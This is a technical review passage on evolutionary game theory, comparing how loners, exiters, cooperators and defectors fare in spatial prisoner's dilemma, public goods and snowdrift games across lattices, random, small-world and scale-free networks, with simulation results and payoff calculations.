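Cooperators can also die out because of the imitation rule. Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues (2019), in *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation*, simulated the two-player game on a full lattice of 400 by 400 players. With b = 1.4, σ = 0.5 and noisy imitation, all three strategies coexisted. When players copied only neighbours who earned more, cooperators soon died out, leaving a few isolated defectors among the loners. Loners dominated under this stricter rule across most combinations of b and σ.

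Cardinot and colleagues attribute the difference to loners and isolated cooperators having equal payoffs. Under noisy imitation, a loner sometimes copies such a cooperator despite the tie, and cooperation can then begin to spread. Under the stricter rule, players never copy a neighbour with an equal payoff, which is also why the isolated defectors remain.

But cooperators don't always die out when players copy only those who earn more. Hauert and Szabó's group games used this rule, and all three strategies coexisted over a wide range of r. Cardinot and colleagues left some sites empty and let players move, and also found coexistence under this rule for a wide range of payoffs, as long as players occupied more than about 59% of the sites.

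On emptier lattices, cooperators often took over, but very low densities favoured loners. With noisy imitation, the population ended up all cooperators or all loners when players occupied between 5% and 10% of the sites. At 5% or less, loners always took over. Cardinot and colleagues explain that cooperators have trouble forming clusters when players are so scattered. Canova and Arenzon warn that chance extinctions easily leave only one strategy when players occupy about 15% of the sites or fewer.

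Movement doesn't change the basic order of outcomes in the group game. In the simulations in *Coupled dynamics of mobility and pattern formation in optional public goods games* (2012), players could move to other sites on an eight-neighbour lattice. Loners still took over at low r and died out at high r at densities of 30%, 50% and 80%. But at r = 2.5, defectors disappeared if the density was low enough.

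### Where pair approximation succeeds and fails

Simulations near a threshold need large lattices and long runs, so researchers also use pair approximation. It estimates larger patterns from pairs of neighbours by assuming that a player's strategy depends only on its immediate neighbour. For example, suppose 10% of players cooperate and half of a cooperator's neighbours also cooperate. The method then estimates the probability of three cooperators in a row as

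$$0.1\times0.5\times0.5=0.025 .$$

On a real lattice, a player with two cooperators in a row beside it may be more likely to cooperate than this estimate assumes. The error matters most when a strategy is rare and survives only in small clusters. This is why the method puts the threshold for cooperators to survive without loners far too low, at about 2.7. The error is even larger in the two-player game, where Hauert and Szabó report a predicted cost ratio of 0.29, compared with 0.021 in simulations.

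Adding loners makes the method much more accurate, because all three strategies are common over most of the range where they coexist. In the group game, its predictions for the shares of all three strategies are close to the simulation results. It also correctly predicts that defectors decline in proportion to r − 2 near the lower threshold.

Pair approximation is less reliable near the threshold where loners die out. In the two-player game, Szabó and Hauert found that it puts this threshold at b = 1.0485 instead of 1.0262. It also predicts that loners decline linearly, whereas the simulations suggest the steeper final drop of directed percolation.

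For b above 1.467, pair approximation predicts that the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners rise and fall in regular cycles across the whole population. The square lattice shows no such population-wide cycles, since its regions are at different stages of the cycle. Pair approximation misses this because it ignores loops, such as the one formed by four players at the corners of a small square. It works better on random networks, where short loops are rare and the predicted cycles do occur.

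More detailed calculations can track each player together with all of its neighbours. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) does this for the game without loners, on networks where each player has four neighbours. The calculated threshold for cooperators is r = 2.5 without noise and approaches 5 as noise increases. The value of 4.526 on Szabó and Hauert's lattice therefore depends on their choice of noise and imitation rule, as does the value of r at which loners die out.

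## How the loner's payoff changes the outcome

Most of the simulations described so far kept the loner's income σ fixed and varied r or b. Raising σ makes loners displace defectors faster and cooperators displace loners more slowly. In the equations for cyclic dominance, the first change reduces the loners' share, because it leaves more cooperators to displace them, while the second increases it. A higher income therefore doesn't always mean more loners. The income at which loners take over also depends heavily on what their partners receive.

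### Exiters on a square lattice

Shen and colleagues studied exiters, whose partners receive nothing, and mapped the outcomes for σ between −0.1 and 1 and b between 1 and 2. Their lattices typically had 5,000 players with four neighbours each, and the noise K was 0.1. The table gives the approximate ranges of σ for each outcome.

| Outcome | b = 1.02 | b = 1.4 | b close to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors win | – | 0 or less | 0 or less |
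| Cooperators and defectors coexist | up to 0.45 | – | – |
| All three coexist | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.30 |
| Cooperators win | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.52 |
| Exiters win | above 0.52 | above 0.52 | above 0.52 |

If the exiters' payoff, σ, is 0 or less, staying out is no better than mutual defection, and exiters die out. Defectors then win if b is above about 1.04. At lower values of b, cooperators can coexist with them. If σ is above about 0.52, exiters take over for any b. Just above this threshold, the population earns little more than half what it would earn from mutual cooperation.

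### Which strategy dies out first

Cooperators win in a narrow range of parameter values between the region where the strategies coexist and the region where exiters take over, because defectors die out first there. In the exiter region, cooperators die out first, and exiters then take over the lattice.

The equations for cyclic dominance suggest why defectors die out in the strip. The defectors' share is proportional to the rate at which cooperators displace exiters, and this rate falls as σ rises. Once defectors are rare enough, a chance fluctuation can eliminate them, as happens in the group game just above r = 2. A high temptation b also makes defectors rarer, as in the game with ordinary loners, which helps explain why the strip is much wider when b is close to 2.

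The far edge of the strip has a different cause. When σ is slightly above one half, small blocks and unfinished rows of cooperators start losing ground to exiters, so cooperators lose to both other strategies. This breaks the cycle, and exiters should take over even on a very large lattice.

In *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, Takesue (2025) simulated a game that is identical to the exiter game when an exploited cooperator earns 0. At b = 1.6, cooperators took over in a similarly narrow range of σ, starting at σ ≈ 0.46. These lattices were at least 120 sites wide and had almost three times as many players as those of Shen and colleagues, so the takeover isn't limited to very small populations. In a much larger lattice, a few defectors might still survive, which would make the range narrower.

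Takesue tested whether full cooperation survives mutation by letting players adopt a random strategy with probability 0.0001 or 0.00000001 per update. Even the lower rate destroyed full cooperation, and in many cases the cooperators' share fell from 100% to zero. Mutant defectors got into the clusters of cooperators and stopped them from expanding, and loners then replaced the defectors.

Cooperation has trouble returning among exiters because isolated cooperators and pairs earn too little. A single cooperator earns nothing, and two neighbouring cooperators earn 1 each, which is less than an exiter's 4σ if σ is above 0.25. Cooperators need something like a two-by-two block to grow, and rare mutations almost never produce one. Among ordinary loners, two neighbouring cooperators earn 1 + 3σ each, which is always more than a loner's 4σ.

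Takesue also made the game harsher for cooperators by giving them a negative payoff S from any partner who defects or stays out. At b = 1.02, changing S from 0 to −0.04 ended the coexistence of cooperators and defectors. At b = 1.6, however, S = −0.16 helped cooperators in simulations without mutation. They could take over from σ = 0.18, although some runs ended with everyone staying out, and at σ = 0.38 they took over in every run. Takesue compares this to raising the temptation to defect, which also helps cooperators take over. In both cases, defectors displace cooperators more easily and may die out as a result. With mutation, a more negative S always meant less cooperation.

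In the original version of this game, loners solve a shared problem for themselves, for example by moving somewhere less exposed to climate change. Cooperating costs a player 1 if the partner also cooperates and 2 if the partner doesn't, while the individual solution costs between 1 and 2. In a well-mixed population, everyone ends up choosing the individual solution. On a square lattice with rare mutation and a benefit of 1.9, the share of cooperators never exceeded 23%.

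### Why exiters become more common, then rarer, then more common again

Shen and colleagues found that, at b = 1.4, as the exiters' income σ increases, their share first rises at the expense of defectors (from σ ≈ 0.21), then falls in favour of cooperators (from 0.30), and then rises at the expense of defectors again (from 0.44). They observe that when exiting suppresses defection, cooperation soon increases.

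The payoffs at single sites may explain why the changes happen at these values, although Shen and colleagues don't make this calculation. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour, and a defector earns 1.4. As σ increases, the exiter's payoff of 4σ exceeds these payoffs one after another.

| Player whose payoff the exiter overtakes | Payoff | Overtaken at σ = | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
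| Cooperator with one cooperating neighbour | 1 | 0.25 | Cooperators displace exiters more slowly, so exiters gain and defectors decline |
| Defector with one cooperating neighbour | 1.4 | 0.35 | Exiters displace defectors faster, so cooperators gain and exiters decline |
| Cooperator with two cooperating neighbours | 2 | 0.50 | Cooperators displace exiters more slowly, so exiters gain and defectors decline |

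The equations for cyclic dominance predict effects that match the simulations in both order and direction. Because of noise, each change happens gradually over a range of σ. For example, when a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour compares itself with an exiter, its probability of switching rises from 0.17 at σ = 0.21 to 0.88 at σ = 0.30.

If this explanation is correct, the share of exiters should start to fall at a higher σ when b is higher, because the exiter's payoff overtakes the defector's at σ = b/4. The two rises should still occur at roughly the same values of σ.

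### Loners and exiters compared

The payoffs loners give their partners make a large difference to takeover. Shen and colleagues argue that these payoffs are "practically irrelevant" to the dynamics, because exiters produce cyclic dominance without them. This is plausible for moderate values of σ, where all three strategies coexist under both rules.

The difference is easier to see if σ is treated as a fee for taking part. Pérez-Martínez, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in costly-access environments*, point out that subtracting σ from every payoff in the ordinary loner game gives a game where loners earn nothing and the others pay σ only if they play. In the exiter game, the same subtraction gives an entry fee that players pay even if their partner doesn't take part. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the subtraction doesn't affect imitation, which depends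 only on payoff differences.

A cooperator's payoff is 1 − σ lower if a neighbour is a loner instead of a cooperator, and 1 lower if that neighbour is an exiter. The table shows how high σ must be for a player who stays out to earn more than a cooperator on the square lattice.

| Cooperator's four neighbours | Loner earns more above σ = | Exiter earns more above σ = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 C, 3 staying out | never | 0.25 |
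| 2 C, 2 staying out | never | 0.50 |
| 3 C, 1 staying out | never | 0.75 |
| 1 C, 1 D, 2 staying out | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 C, 1 D, 1 staying out | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Without defectors, loners never displace cooperators for any loner's payoff σ below 1, the payoff from mutual cooperation. If no defectors are nearby, a cooperator with at least one cooperating neighbour always earns more than a loner. Exiters, by contrast, can displace cooperators without defectors.

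Simulations confirm that ordinary loners don't take over at σ ≈ 0.52. In *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, Szolnoki and Chen (2020) simulated them on lattices of 800 by 800 players with b = 1.1 and the same noise level, K = 0.1. All three strategies coexisted at σ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, where exiters would have taken over.

The two rules may also lead to different outcomes when the temptation is high. With σ = 0.3, Canova and Arenzon found that cooperators, defectors and ordinary loners coexist up to b = 2. With exiters, cooperators can win when b is above about 1.9, but only if σ is at least about 0.3. Because σ = 0.3 is at the edge of that range, this comparison is weaker evidence than the results at high σ.

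In a well-mixed population, both versions of the two-player game end with everyone staying out. The partner's payoff still affects how easily cooperators could return if there were no defectors. Any positive share of cooperators can grow among ordinary loners, but among exiters a cooperator earns x on average, where x is the share of cooperators. Cooperation then grows only if x is above σ. With σ = 0.5, more than half the population would have to cooperate at the start.

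This barrier is typical of a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare each if they hunt alone. Hunting the stag gives the higher payoff if the partner joins in, but hunting the hare is safer. Takesue notes that in the exiter game, cooperating corresponds to hunting the stag and staying out to hunting the hare. Ordinary loners remove the risk because a cooperator whose partner stays out still receives σ.

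### Entry fees on a random network

In the entry-fee game of Pérez-Martínez and colleagues, players either abstain for free or pay a fee t for each potential partner. If both players take part, a cooperator pays a further 1 to give the other a benefit B. Adding t to every payoff turns this into an exiter game with σ = t, in which mutual cooperators each get B − 1 and an exploited cooperator loses 1.

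The researchers simulated random regular graphs of 10,000 players with four neighbours each. Everyone abstained in the end if B was below 1 + 4t, which is 1.4 for a fee of 0.1 and 2.2 for a fee of 0.3. At this threshold, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and three abstaining neighbours earns a net benefit of B − 1, which exactly covers the four fees. In the exiter game, this means everyone abstains if σ is more than a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

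On the square lattice, exiters needed about half of that payoff to take over. The difference is plausible because four cooperators on a lattice can form a block in which each has two cooperating neighbours, while such blocks are rare in a random network. The entry-fee game is also much harsher near its threshold. With t = 0.1 and B = 1.4, mutual cooperation yields only 0.4 before fees, while exploiting a cooperator yields 1.4.

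Above the threshold, abstention was no longer the only possible outcome. For B up to about 4.2, every run ended with a single strategy, but any of the three could win. At higher values of B, all three coexisted. In a well-mixed population, everyone eventually abstained, whatever the value of B.

### Loners in the snowdrift game

Loners need a higher income if defectors can't drive the payoff from taking part down to zero. In the snowdrift game, a snowdrift blocks two drivers, who can each shovel or wait. A driver who shovels alone does all the work but still gets home, so cooperating with a defector is better than mutual defection. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, in *Evolutionary snowdrift game with loners*, use these payoffs, where u is between 0 and 1 and measures the cost of shovelling:

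| | against C | against D | against L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1 | 1 − u | σ |
| **D** | 1 + u | 0 | σ |
| **L** | σ | σ | σ |

In a well-mixed population without loners, a fraction 1 − u of players cooperate, and each player earns 1 − u² per encounter. Loners therefore take over if σ is above

$$1-u^2,$$

and otherwise die out. With σ = 0.5, loners take over when u is above 0.707. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, any positive σ is enough, because without loners defectors would eventually be the only players left and earn nothing.

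Zhong and colleagues found that loners never took over on square lattices of 100 by 100 players. Loners either died out or coexisted with both other strategies, and cooperators survived at every combination of u and σ. For σ = 0.5, loners died out at u = 0.55 but coexisted with the others at u = 0.65, a value at which they would have died out in a well-mixed population. Where all three strategies coexisted, a higher σ increased the share of cooperators and reduced the share of defectors.

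Zhong and colleagues could predict fairly well where loners survive from the game without them. Loners can persist if the cooperators' share in that game is below

$$1-\sqrt{1-\sigma},$$

or about 29% for σ = 0.5. This is the share of cooperators at which loners start to win in a well-mixed population. Space changes how many players cooperate at a given cost, but loners seem to need roughly the same scarcity of cooperators in both settings.

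### Abstaining some of the time

Players can also abstain only some of the time. In *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner’s dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (2018), Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues gave each player on a 102 by 102 square lattice a fixed probability of abstaining from each encounter. If either partner abstained, both received the loner's payoff, σ. Players copied their neighbours' abstention probabilities along with their choice to cooperate or defect.

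If two neighbours take part with probabilities p and q, and the game would pay the first player g, that player earns on average

$$\sigma+pq\,(g-\sigma).$$

Two players who each take part one time in eight play in only one of 64 encounters. An occasional participant therefore risks little against defectors but can still earn more than σ from cooperators. Someone who always abstains earns exactly σ from every neighbour.

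In most of the simulations with b below 1.9 and σ below 0.8, players who always abstained died out. Cooperation was more common than in the ordinary loner game, even when players updated one at a time and copied only neighbours who earned more. Cardinot and colleagues suggest that occasional abstention protects cooperators before they have formed clusters, but that it later prevents cooperators from taking over, and they continue to coexist with defectors.

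### Raising the income or making players reluctant to switch

*Spatial voluntary public goods games with tunable loners' payoff* (2020) ties the loner's income to r in a group game on a square lattice. It reports that a higher income makes loners less likely to survive and strengthens cooperators, while loners with a low income can take over the whole population.

The equations for cyclic dominance offer a possible explanation. The cooperators' share is proportional to the rate at which loners displace defectors. If the loners' payoff is small, this rate may be so low that cooperators become rare and die out by chance, after which loners displace the remaining defectors. This would differ from the takeover by exiters with high payoffs, who win because cooperators can't resist their invasion.

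Making loners less willing to switch strategies doesn't necessarily help them either. Szolnoki and Chen reduced the probability that players of one strategy would copy a neighbour. While all three strategies coexisted, this increased the share of the strategy that displaces the reluctant players: reluctant loners helped cooperators, reluctant defectors helped loners, and reluctant cooperators helped defectors. At σ = 0.85, making cooperators sufficiently reluctant to switch eliminated the loners and left cooperators and defectors coexisting.

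An outside reward can also raise the payoff for staying out. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* models a well-mixed population in which players can agree to a commitment before they play. If only committed players who cooperate receive a reward, a higher loner's payoff σ mainly reduces the number who commit and then defect. If all committed players who don't defect receive it, players can commit, stay out and collect both σ and the reward. As σ rises, more players then stay out and fewer cooperate conditionally.

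### Non-participants who help or harm the public good

In all these models, people who stay out do not affect the public good itself. In *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for a group game in a finite, well-mixed population. For example, patients who switch to private healthcare may relieve an overcrowded public system, while an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group makes the group less useful to its other members.

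Each non-participant adds an amount h to the pot after the contributions of 1 have been multiplied by r. Participants divide the result equally, and h is negative if non-participants do harm. The model also includes punishers, who contribute and pay to fine defectors. With groups of five and rare mutations, punishers prevail, meaning that the population spends more than half its time in the all-punisher state, under these approximate conditions:

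| Effect of each non-participant, h | Required r if σ = 1 | Required σ if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | at least 1.4 | above 0.6 |
| 0 | at least 2 | above 0 |
| −1 | above 3 | above −0.3, but below 1 |

Help from non-participants lowers the required r because it makes joining a group of contributors more attractive. But defectors share the help too. In a group of five where everyone else is a helpful non-participant, two defectors each receive 1.5 without contributing, three each receive about 0.67, and four each receive 0.25. Five defectors receive nothing because the group has no non-participants to help them.

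The average over these four groups is about 0.6h, so staying out beats defecting on average only if

$$\sigma>0.6h .$$

Song and colleagues use this comparison, known as risk dominance, to explain the threshold for σ in the first row. With r = 3, h = 1 and σ = 0.5, non-participants no longer displace defectors, and the population consists entirely of defectors virtually all the time. Without the help, it would consist entirely of punishers 86% of the time.

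Non-participants are more likely to take over when they reduce the payoffs of those who take part. With r = 3, h = −1 and σ = 1, the population spends 85% of its time with everyone staying out and 13% with everyone punishing. Two contributors in a group with three harmful non-participants earn 0.5 each, compared with 2 if the non-participants had no effect. This is less than the 1 that non-participants earn, so two contributors can't restart cooperation. Three contributors with two harmful non-participants earn about 1.33 each, so they could restart it. As with exiters on the lattice, cooperators need a larger group to recover when non-participants are harmful.

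## Takeover on random, small-world and scale-free networks

On a large square lattice with σ = 0.3, ordinary loners do not take over the two-player game at any temptation b between 1 and 2. On a random regular graph, where every player also has four neighbours but the links are random, they often take over when b is high. Both networks use the same payoffs and imitation rule, so the difference must come from the arrangement of the links.

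### Why random links synchronise the cycle

On the lattice, a player's neighbours often share another neighbour. The players to the north and east, for example, are both next to the player to the north-east, so the four form a square. Random regular graphs have very few such short loops, and Szabó and Hauert note that the average loop gets longer as the network grows. The network around any one player therefore looks like a tree, with 4 players one step away, 12 two steps away and 36 three steps away.

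This branching shortens the distances between players. In a random regular graph of a million players, a typical pair is about a dozen steps apart, compared with 500 on a square lattice of the same size. Strategies can also spread much faster. Each player at the edge of a growing domain on a tree has three new players ahead, so the edge can triple in size with every step, while on the lattice it lengthens slowly. A successful strategy can therefore spread through most of the network before the others recover anywhere.

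Distant regions of a lattice go through their local cycles at different times, but according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, random links synchronise these cycles. Defection then spreads everywhere at about the same time, followed soon by staying out, and the shares of the strategies oscillate across the whole network.

Random links also leave cooperators more exposed. A diamond-shaped cluster of 181 players on the lattice has 36 on its edge, while a cluster of 161 players on a tree, made up of everyone within four steps of one player, has 108. When a defector invades a large group of cooperators on a tree, each newly converted defector has one defector behind it and three cooperators ahead. It earns 3b, while the cooperators ahead earn 3, so defectors have the advantage at any b above 1. Beside a straight edge on the lattice, a defector touches only one cooperator and earns b, which is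 less than the cooperator's 3.

Szabó and Hauert found that cooperators, and the population as a whole, earned clearly less on the random graph than on the lattice. They attribute this to the random links, which make it harder for cooperators to form clusters and easier for defectors to exploit them.

### From steady coexistence to takeover

On the random graph with σ = 0.3 and noise K = 0.1, loners die out if b is below about 1.04. Above that, all three strategies coexist in steady shares until b reaches 1.485, where regular oscillations begin. This change is a Hopf bifurcation, above which the oscillations that follow a disturbance grow to a fixed size instead of dying down. That size increases with b. From about 1.82, the oscillations keep growing until one strategy dies out, and the population soon becomes uniform.

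Pair approximation predicts all three changes well.

| Change as b rises | Simulations on the random graph | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Loners begin to survive | 1.0386 | 1.0485 |
| Regular oscillations begin | 1.485 | 1.467 |
| Oscillations grow until a strategy dies out | about 1.82 | about 1.85 |

Szabó and Hauert ran simulations of a million players at b = 1.8, starting from random mixes of the strategies. About 87% of the runs ended with only loners and 13% with only defectors. This value of b is just below the estimated threshold of 1.82, but near the threshold even regular oscillations probably make some strategies so rare that chance can eliminate them.

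The payoffs show how a typical run can lead to loner takeover:

1. Defectors spread through the cooperators. A defector with three cooperators ahead of it earns 5.4, while each of those cooperators earns 3.
2. Cooperators become scarce, and defectors have few left to exploit. A defector with three defectors and one loner as neighbours earns 0.3, while the loner earns 1.2. Loners spread rapidly.
3. Loners now occupy most of the network. Any two neighbouring cooperators who have survived among them earn 1.9 each, so cooperation begins to spread again.
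4. The growing number of cooperators gives the remaining defectors new players to exploit, and the cycle repeats with larger swings.
5. In one of the low points, the last cooperators disappear. Defectors with at least one defecting neighbour now earn 0.9 or less, so loners displace them. A solitary defector among loners earns the same 1.2 as they do, but chance soon removes it. Only loners remain.

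*Evolutionary games on graphs* confirms that cooperators usually die out first in such runs. Loners must have died out first in the 13% of runs that defectors won, and defectors then displaced the cooperators. Cooperators would have taken over if defectors had died out first, but Szabó and Hauert report no such outcome at b = 1.8.

Cooperators are probably the most vulnerable because they are the only players with no advantage when alone. A single defector among cooperators earns 7.2 while its neighbours earn 3, and a single loner among defectors earns 1.2 while the defectors earn 0.3.

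### Random graphs on which defectors won

Defectors can win the exiter game on a random graph. Shen and colleagues built their random networks by rewiring 99% of a lattice's links while keeping four neighbours per player. With b = 1.4 and an exit payoff σ between about 0.30 and 0.35, network-wide oscillations wiped out the exiters and defectors then took over, although exiting had a much higher payoff than mutual defection. On the lattice, all three strategies coexist at these payoffs.

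| Simulations | Players | A loner's or exiter's partner receives | b | σ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Hauert | up to 1,000,000 | σ | 1.4 | 0.3 | Steady coexistence |
| Szabó and Hauert | 1,000,000 | σ | 1.8 | 0.3 | Loners win 87% of runs, defectors 13% |
| Shen and colleagues | about 5,000 | nothing | 1.4 | 0.30–0.35 | Defectors win |

Network size is one likely reason for the difference. Chance fluctuations in a strategy's share shrink with the square root of the population, so they are about 14 times as large among 5,000 players as among a million. These fluctuations can keep restarting oscillations that would die down in a larger network. A strategy also disappears from the smaller network once its share falls below 0.02%, which is one player in 5,000 but 200 in a million. Shen and colleagues say they took care to eliminate finite-size effects, but they attribute the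 defectors' victory to oscillations that grew large enough to drive exiters extinct, and such extinctions happen more easily in a small network.

The payoff to partners is a less convincing explanation. Cooperators need a larger group to recover among exiters than among loners. This could make the oscillations larger, but it should endanger cooperators more than exiters.

The exiter runs may differ from the loner runs at b = 1.8 more because of their lower temptation (b = 1.4) than because of the payoff to partners. In the equations for cyclic dominance, loners become rarer when defectors displace cooperators more slowly, as they probably do at b = 1.4. This would bring exiters closer to extinction at the low point of each oscillation. Shen and colleagues did find that the exiters' share had the largest swings.

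The starting mix of strategies could also affect which one dies out first, as Szabó and Hauert point out for their runs, but Shen and colleagues don't specify the mix they used. None of these differences explains why defectors won only in a narrow range of σ, with cooperators winning just above it. Running both games on the same graphs, from the same starting mixes and at several network sizes, would distinguish between the possible causes.

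### Small-world networks

A small-world network lies between a lattice and a random graph. Most links join nearby players, but a few connect distant ones. Szabó and Vukov (2004), in *Cooperation for volunteering and partially random partnerships*, tested how much randomness is enough to enlarge the oscillations. They either permanently replaced some of the lattice's links with random ones or temporarily replaced some neighbours with random partners at each step. Every player still had four partners. An exploited cooperator earned −0.1 instead of 0, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable with those for the random regular graph.

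At b = 1.5, the shares of the three strategies became steady on the plain lattice. When only 3% of links or partners were random, the shares kept oscillating across the whole network. One cycle took about 50 time units, and each player had on average one chance to copy a neighbour per time unit. Larger oscillations took longer.

With 3% randomness, oscillations started at b ≈ 1.38 for permanent links and at b ≈ 1.20 for temporary partners. At b = 1.5, replacing just over 1% of partners at each step was enough to start oscillations. Temporary partners probably have a stronger effect because they keep connecting different parts of the lattice, while a permanent link always joins the same two places. If all partners were random at every step, the population behaved as if well mixed and only loners survived.

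Szabó and Vukov simulated more than a million players because smaller populations quickly lost strategies through chance fluctuations. This supports the idea that exiters died out on smaller random graphs partly because of the networks' size. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a small-world network behaves much like a random regular graph once more than about 10% of its links are random.

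Shen and colleagues attribute the oscillations mainly to the loss of squares. The more links they rewired, the fewer squares remained and the larger the oscillations became. With 3% of links rewired, the network was much more compact than the lattice but kept most of its squares, and the oscillations were only slightly larger. At b = 1.4 the outcomes were the same as on the lattice, but at b = 1.02 the small-world network supported coexistence of all three strategies more easily.

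Squares seem to be only part of the explanation, because a few random encounters with temporary partners can synchronise the population even though the underlying lattice keeps all its squares. Permanently rewiring 3% of links also leaves about 89% of the original squares intact, since a square is lost only if at least one of its four links is rewired. Long-range contacts therefore seem able to start the oscillations by themselves, while squares may limit how large the oscillations become.

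Random links don't enlarge oscillations in every version of the game. In *Spatial prisoner's dilemma game with volunteering in Newman-Watts small-world networks*, Wu, Xu and colleagues added long-range links to a lattice of 40,000 players without removing existing ones. Players compared average payoffs per neighbour instead of total payoffs. A player could change strategy spontaneously if all its neighbours had the same strategy and the same average payoff.

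With σ = 0.3, strong oscillations appeared only when the temptation was very low and there were many random links. At b = 1.02, for instance, they appeared when each player added a long-range link with probability 0.5 for each of its four lattice links. At high temptation, where the random regular graph has its largest oscillations, the fluctuations stayed small.

The rule for spontaneous changes explains much of this difference. Players that change spontaneously choose a new strategy with probabilities proportional to certain payoffs. For a defector surrounded by defectors, these payoffs are 0 for cooperating or defecting and σ for staying out. Such a defector always becomes a loner, so large clusters of defectors soon break up. High temptation and tightly clustered neighbours help these clusters form, which leads to frequent changes and keeps fluctuations small. With low temptation and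 many random links, large clusters rarely form, and the shares can rise or fall for longer before reversing.

Loners were the majority at high temptation or on very random networks, but spontaneous changes prevented a permanent takeover. At b = 1.02, loners were least common when the probability of adding a long-range link was about 0.1. Wu and colleagues suggest that cooperation spreads most easily at this probability because the network has both many local connections and short paths between distant players.

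### Scale-free networks

In the networks discussed so far, players have equal or fairly similar numbers of neighbours. In a scale-free network, most players have only a few links, while a small number of hubs have very many. This unequal structure greatly helps cooperation if players compare total payoffs, because hubs play more games and can earn far more than their neighbours.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* illustrates this with two connected hubs, one cooperating and one defecting, in a game without loners. Each hub has 49 other neighbours, half of them cooperators at first. With b = 1.5, the defecting hub initially earns about 38 and the cooperating hub about 25. But neighbours tend to copy their hub. If they all did, the cooperating hub would earn 49 and the defecting hub only 1.5, from its link to the cooperating hub. In simulations, the cooperating hub eventually earned more, and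 the defecting hub became likely to copy it.

Exiters face the same difficulty. An exiter with four neighbours earns 4σ, which is always less than 4, so a cooperating hub earns more once four of its neighbours cooperate. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, cooperators remained common at b = 2 until σ reached about 0.48. Above that, the exiters' share increased steadily, but they took over only at σ ≈ 0.91, compared with about 0.52 on the square lattice.

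An exiting hub is a stronger competitor because it also earns σ from each of its many neighbours. A cooperating hub with the same number of neighbours earns more only if more than a fraction σ of them cooperate. This may help explain why exiters can eventually take over when σ is close to 1.

At b = 4, the results were similar, except that defectors were more common than cooperators at lower exit payoffs. Some cooperation survived even though this temptation is far outside the usual range. Where all three strategies coexisted, hubs mostly cooperated and players with few neighbours switched between defecting and exiting. The shares of the three strategies fluctuated irregularly instead of oscillating across the network.

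Scale-free networks therefore damp the regular oscillations seen on the random graph, but this result depends on how players compare payoffs. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, dividing payoffs by the number of neighbours removes most of the advantage that hubs give cooperators in the game without loners. The same change would probably let exiters take over at a lower σ, since a hub could no longer outearn its neighbours just by playing more games.

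### Lattices with empty sites

Leaving some sites of a lattice permanently empty also damps oscillations. Canova and Arenzon simulated the two-player game with b = 1.4 and σ = 0.3. The strategies' shares oscillated several times before settling on a full lattice, but settled with hardly any repeated swings when a quarter of the sites were empty.

Damping doesn't necessarily help loners survive. Removing up to about 30% of the players had little effect on the temptation b at which loners died out. But when players occupied between about 59% and 70% of the sites, loners died out over a much wider range of b. At 65% occupancy, they disappeared at any b below about 1.5, leaving the ordinary game between cooperators and defectors.

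This is surprising because defectors were usually common in this range, and loners on a full lattice die out only when defectors are rare. Canova and Arenzon suggest that the thin, irregular clusters of occupied sites don't give loners enough support. The payoffs are consistent with this. A loner earns σ from each occupied neighbouring site, so it earns 1.2 on a full lattice but only 0.3 at a dead end with one neighbour. If that neighbour is a defector with no cooperators or other loners beside it, the defector also earns 0.3, so the loner has no advantage.

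Cooperators can benefit here from a higher temptation to defect (b). At 65% occupancy, they did poorly at some values of b where loners were absent, but recovered once b was high enough for loners to survive.

Below the percolation threshold, at about 59% occupancy, the lattice breaks up into separate clusters. If players can't move, each cluster develops on its own until almost nobody changes strategy. Loners may take over some clusters, but they can't spread to the others.

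### Moving players

Movement reconnects these clusters. When Canova and Arenzon let players move at random to neighbouring empty sites, all three strategies kept displacing one another even well below the percolation threshold. There was also no longer a range in which loners died out. More frequent movement generally increased the loners' share and reduced those of cooperators and defectors.

*Coupled dynamics of mobility and pattern formation in optional public goods games* models the group game with cooperators and defectors who leave when their recent earnings are negative and also occasionally move at random. With r = 2.5 and σ = 1, the cooperators' share fluctuated more when random movement was more frequent and when the population was denser. The paper attributes this to more frequent meetings between players with different strategies, which give defectors more chances to enter clusters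 of cooperators.

Movement reduced cooperation most in sparse populations. According to the curves fitted to the simulations, raising the probability of random movement from 1% to 10% reduced the share of cooperators from about 88% to 50% when players occupied 30% of the sites. At 70% occupancy, the share fell only from about 47% to 40%.

Movement also helped loners persist at higher values of r. At 30% occupancy, the same increase in movement raised the value of r at which loners vanished from about 4 to 5.5. In these simulations, a few cooperators and defectors became loners at random, so loners could always return after a chance extinction.

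In the two-player game, Cardinot and colleagues made players more likely to move if they earned less than the average in their neighbourhood. The cycle had stopped on a full lattice when players copied only neighbours who earned more, but this movement, together with some empty sites, restored it. Cooperators first declined while loners displaced most of the defectors. The surviving clusters of cooperators then spread among the loners.

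Movement can help here by bringing isolated cooperators together, since two cooperators who meet can both earn more than the loners around them. Movement therefore revives the cycle, whereas in the group game it mainly enlarges existing fluctuations.

### Players who adapt at different speeds

Oscillations can also shrink if some players change strategy more readily than others. Masuda (2008), in *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, simulated the voluntary public goods game in a well-mixed population of 200 players, with groups of five, r = 3 and σ = 1. A player copied only those who earned more, with a probability equal to the payoff difference multiplied by the player's own adaptation rate. This rate stayed the same when the player changed strategy.

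When everyone adapted at the same rate, the oscillations grew, as they tend to in small populations, until one strategy was left, usually loners. When adaptation rates varied by up to 40% above or below the average, all three strategies typically lasted longer. When they varied by up to 80%, so that the fastest players could adapt nine times as quickly as the slowest, the oscillations were even more stable.

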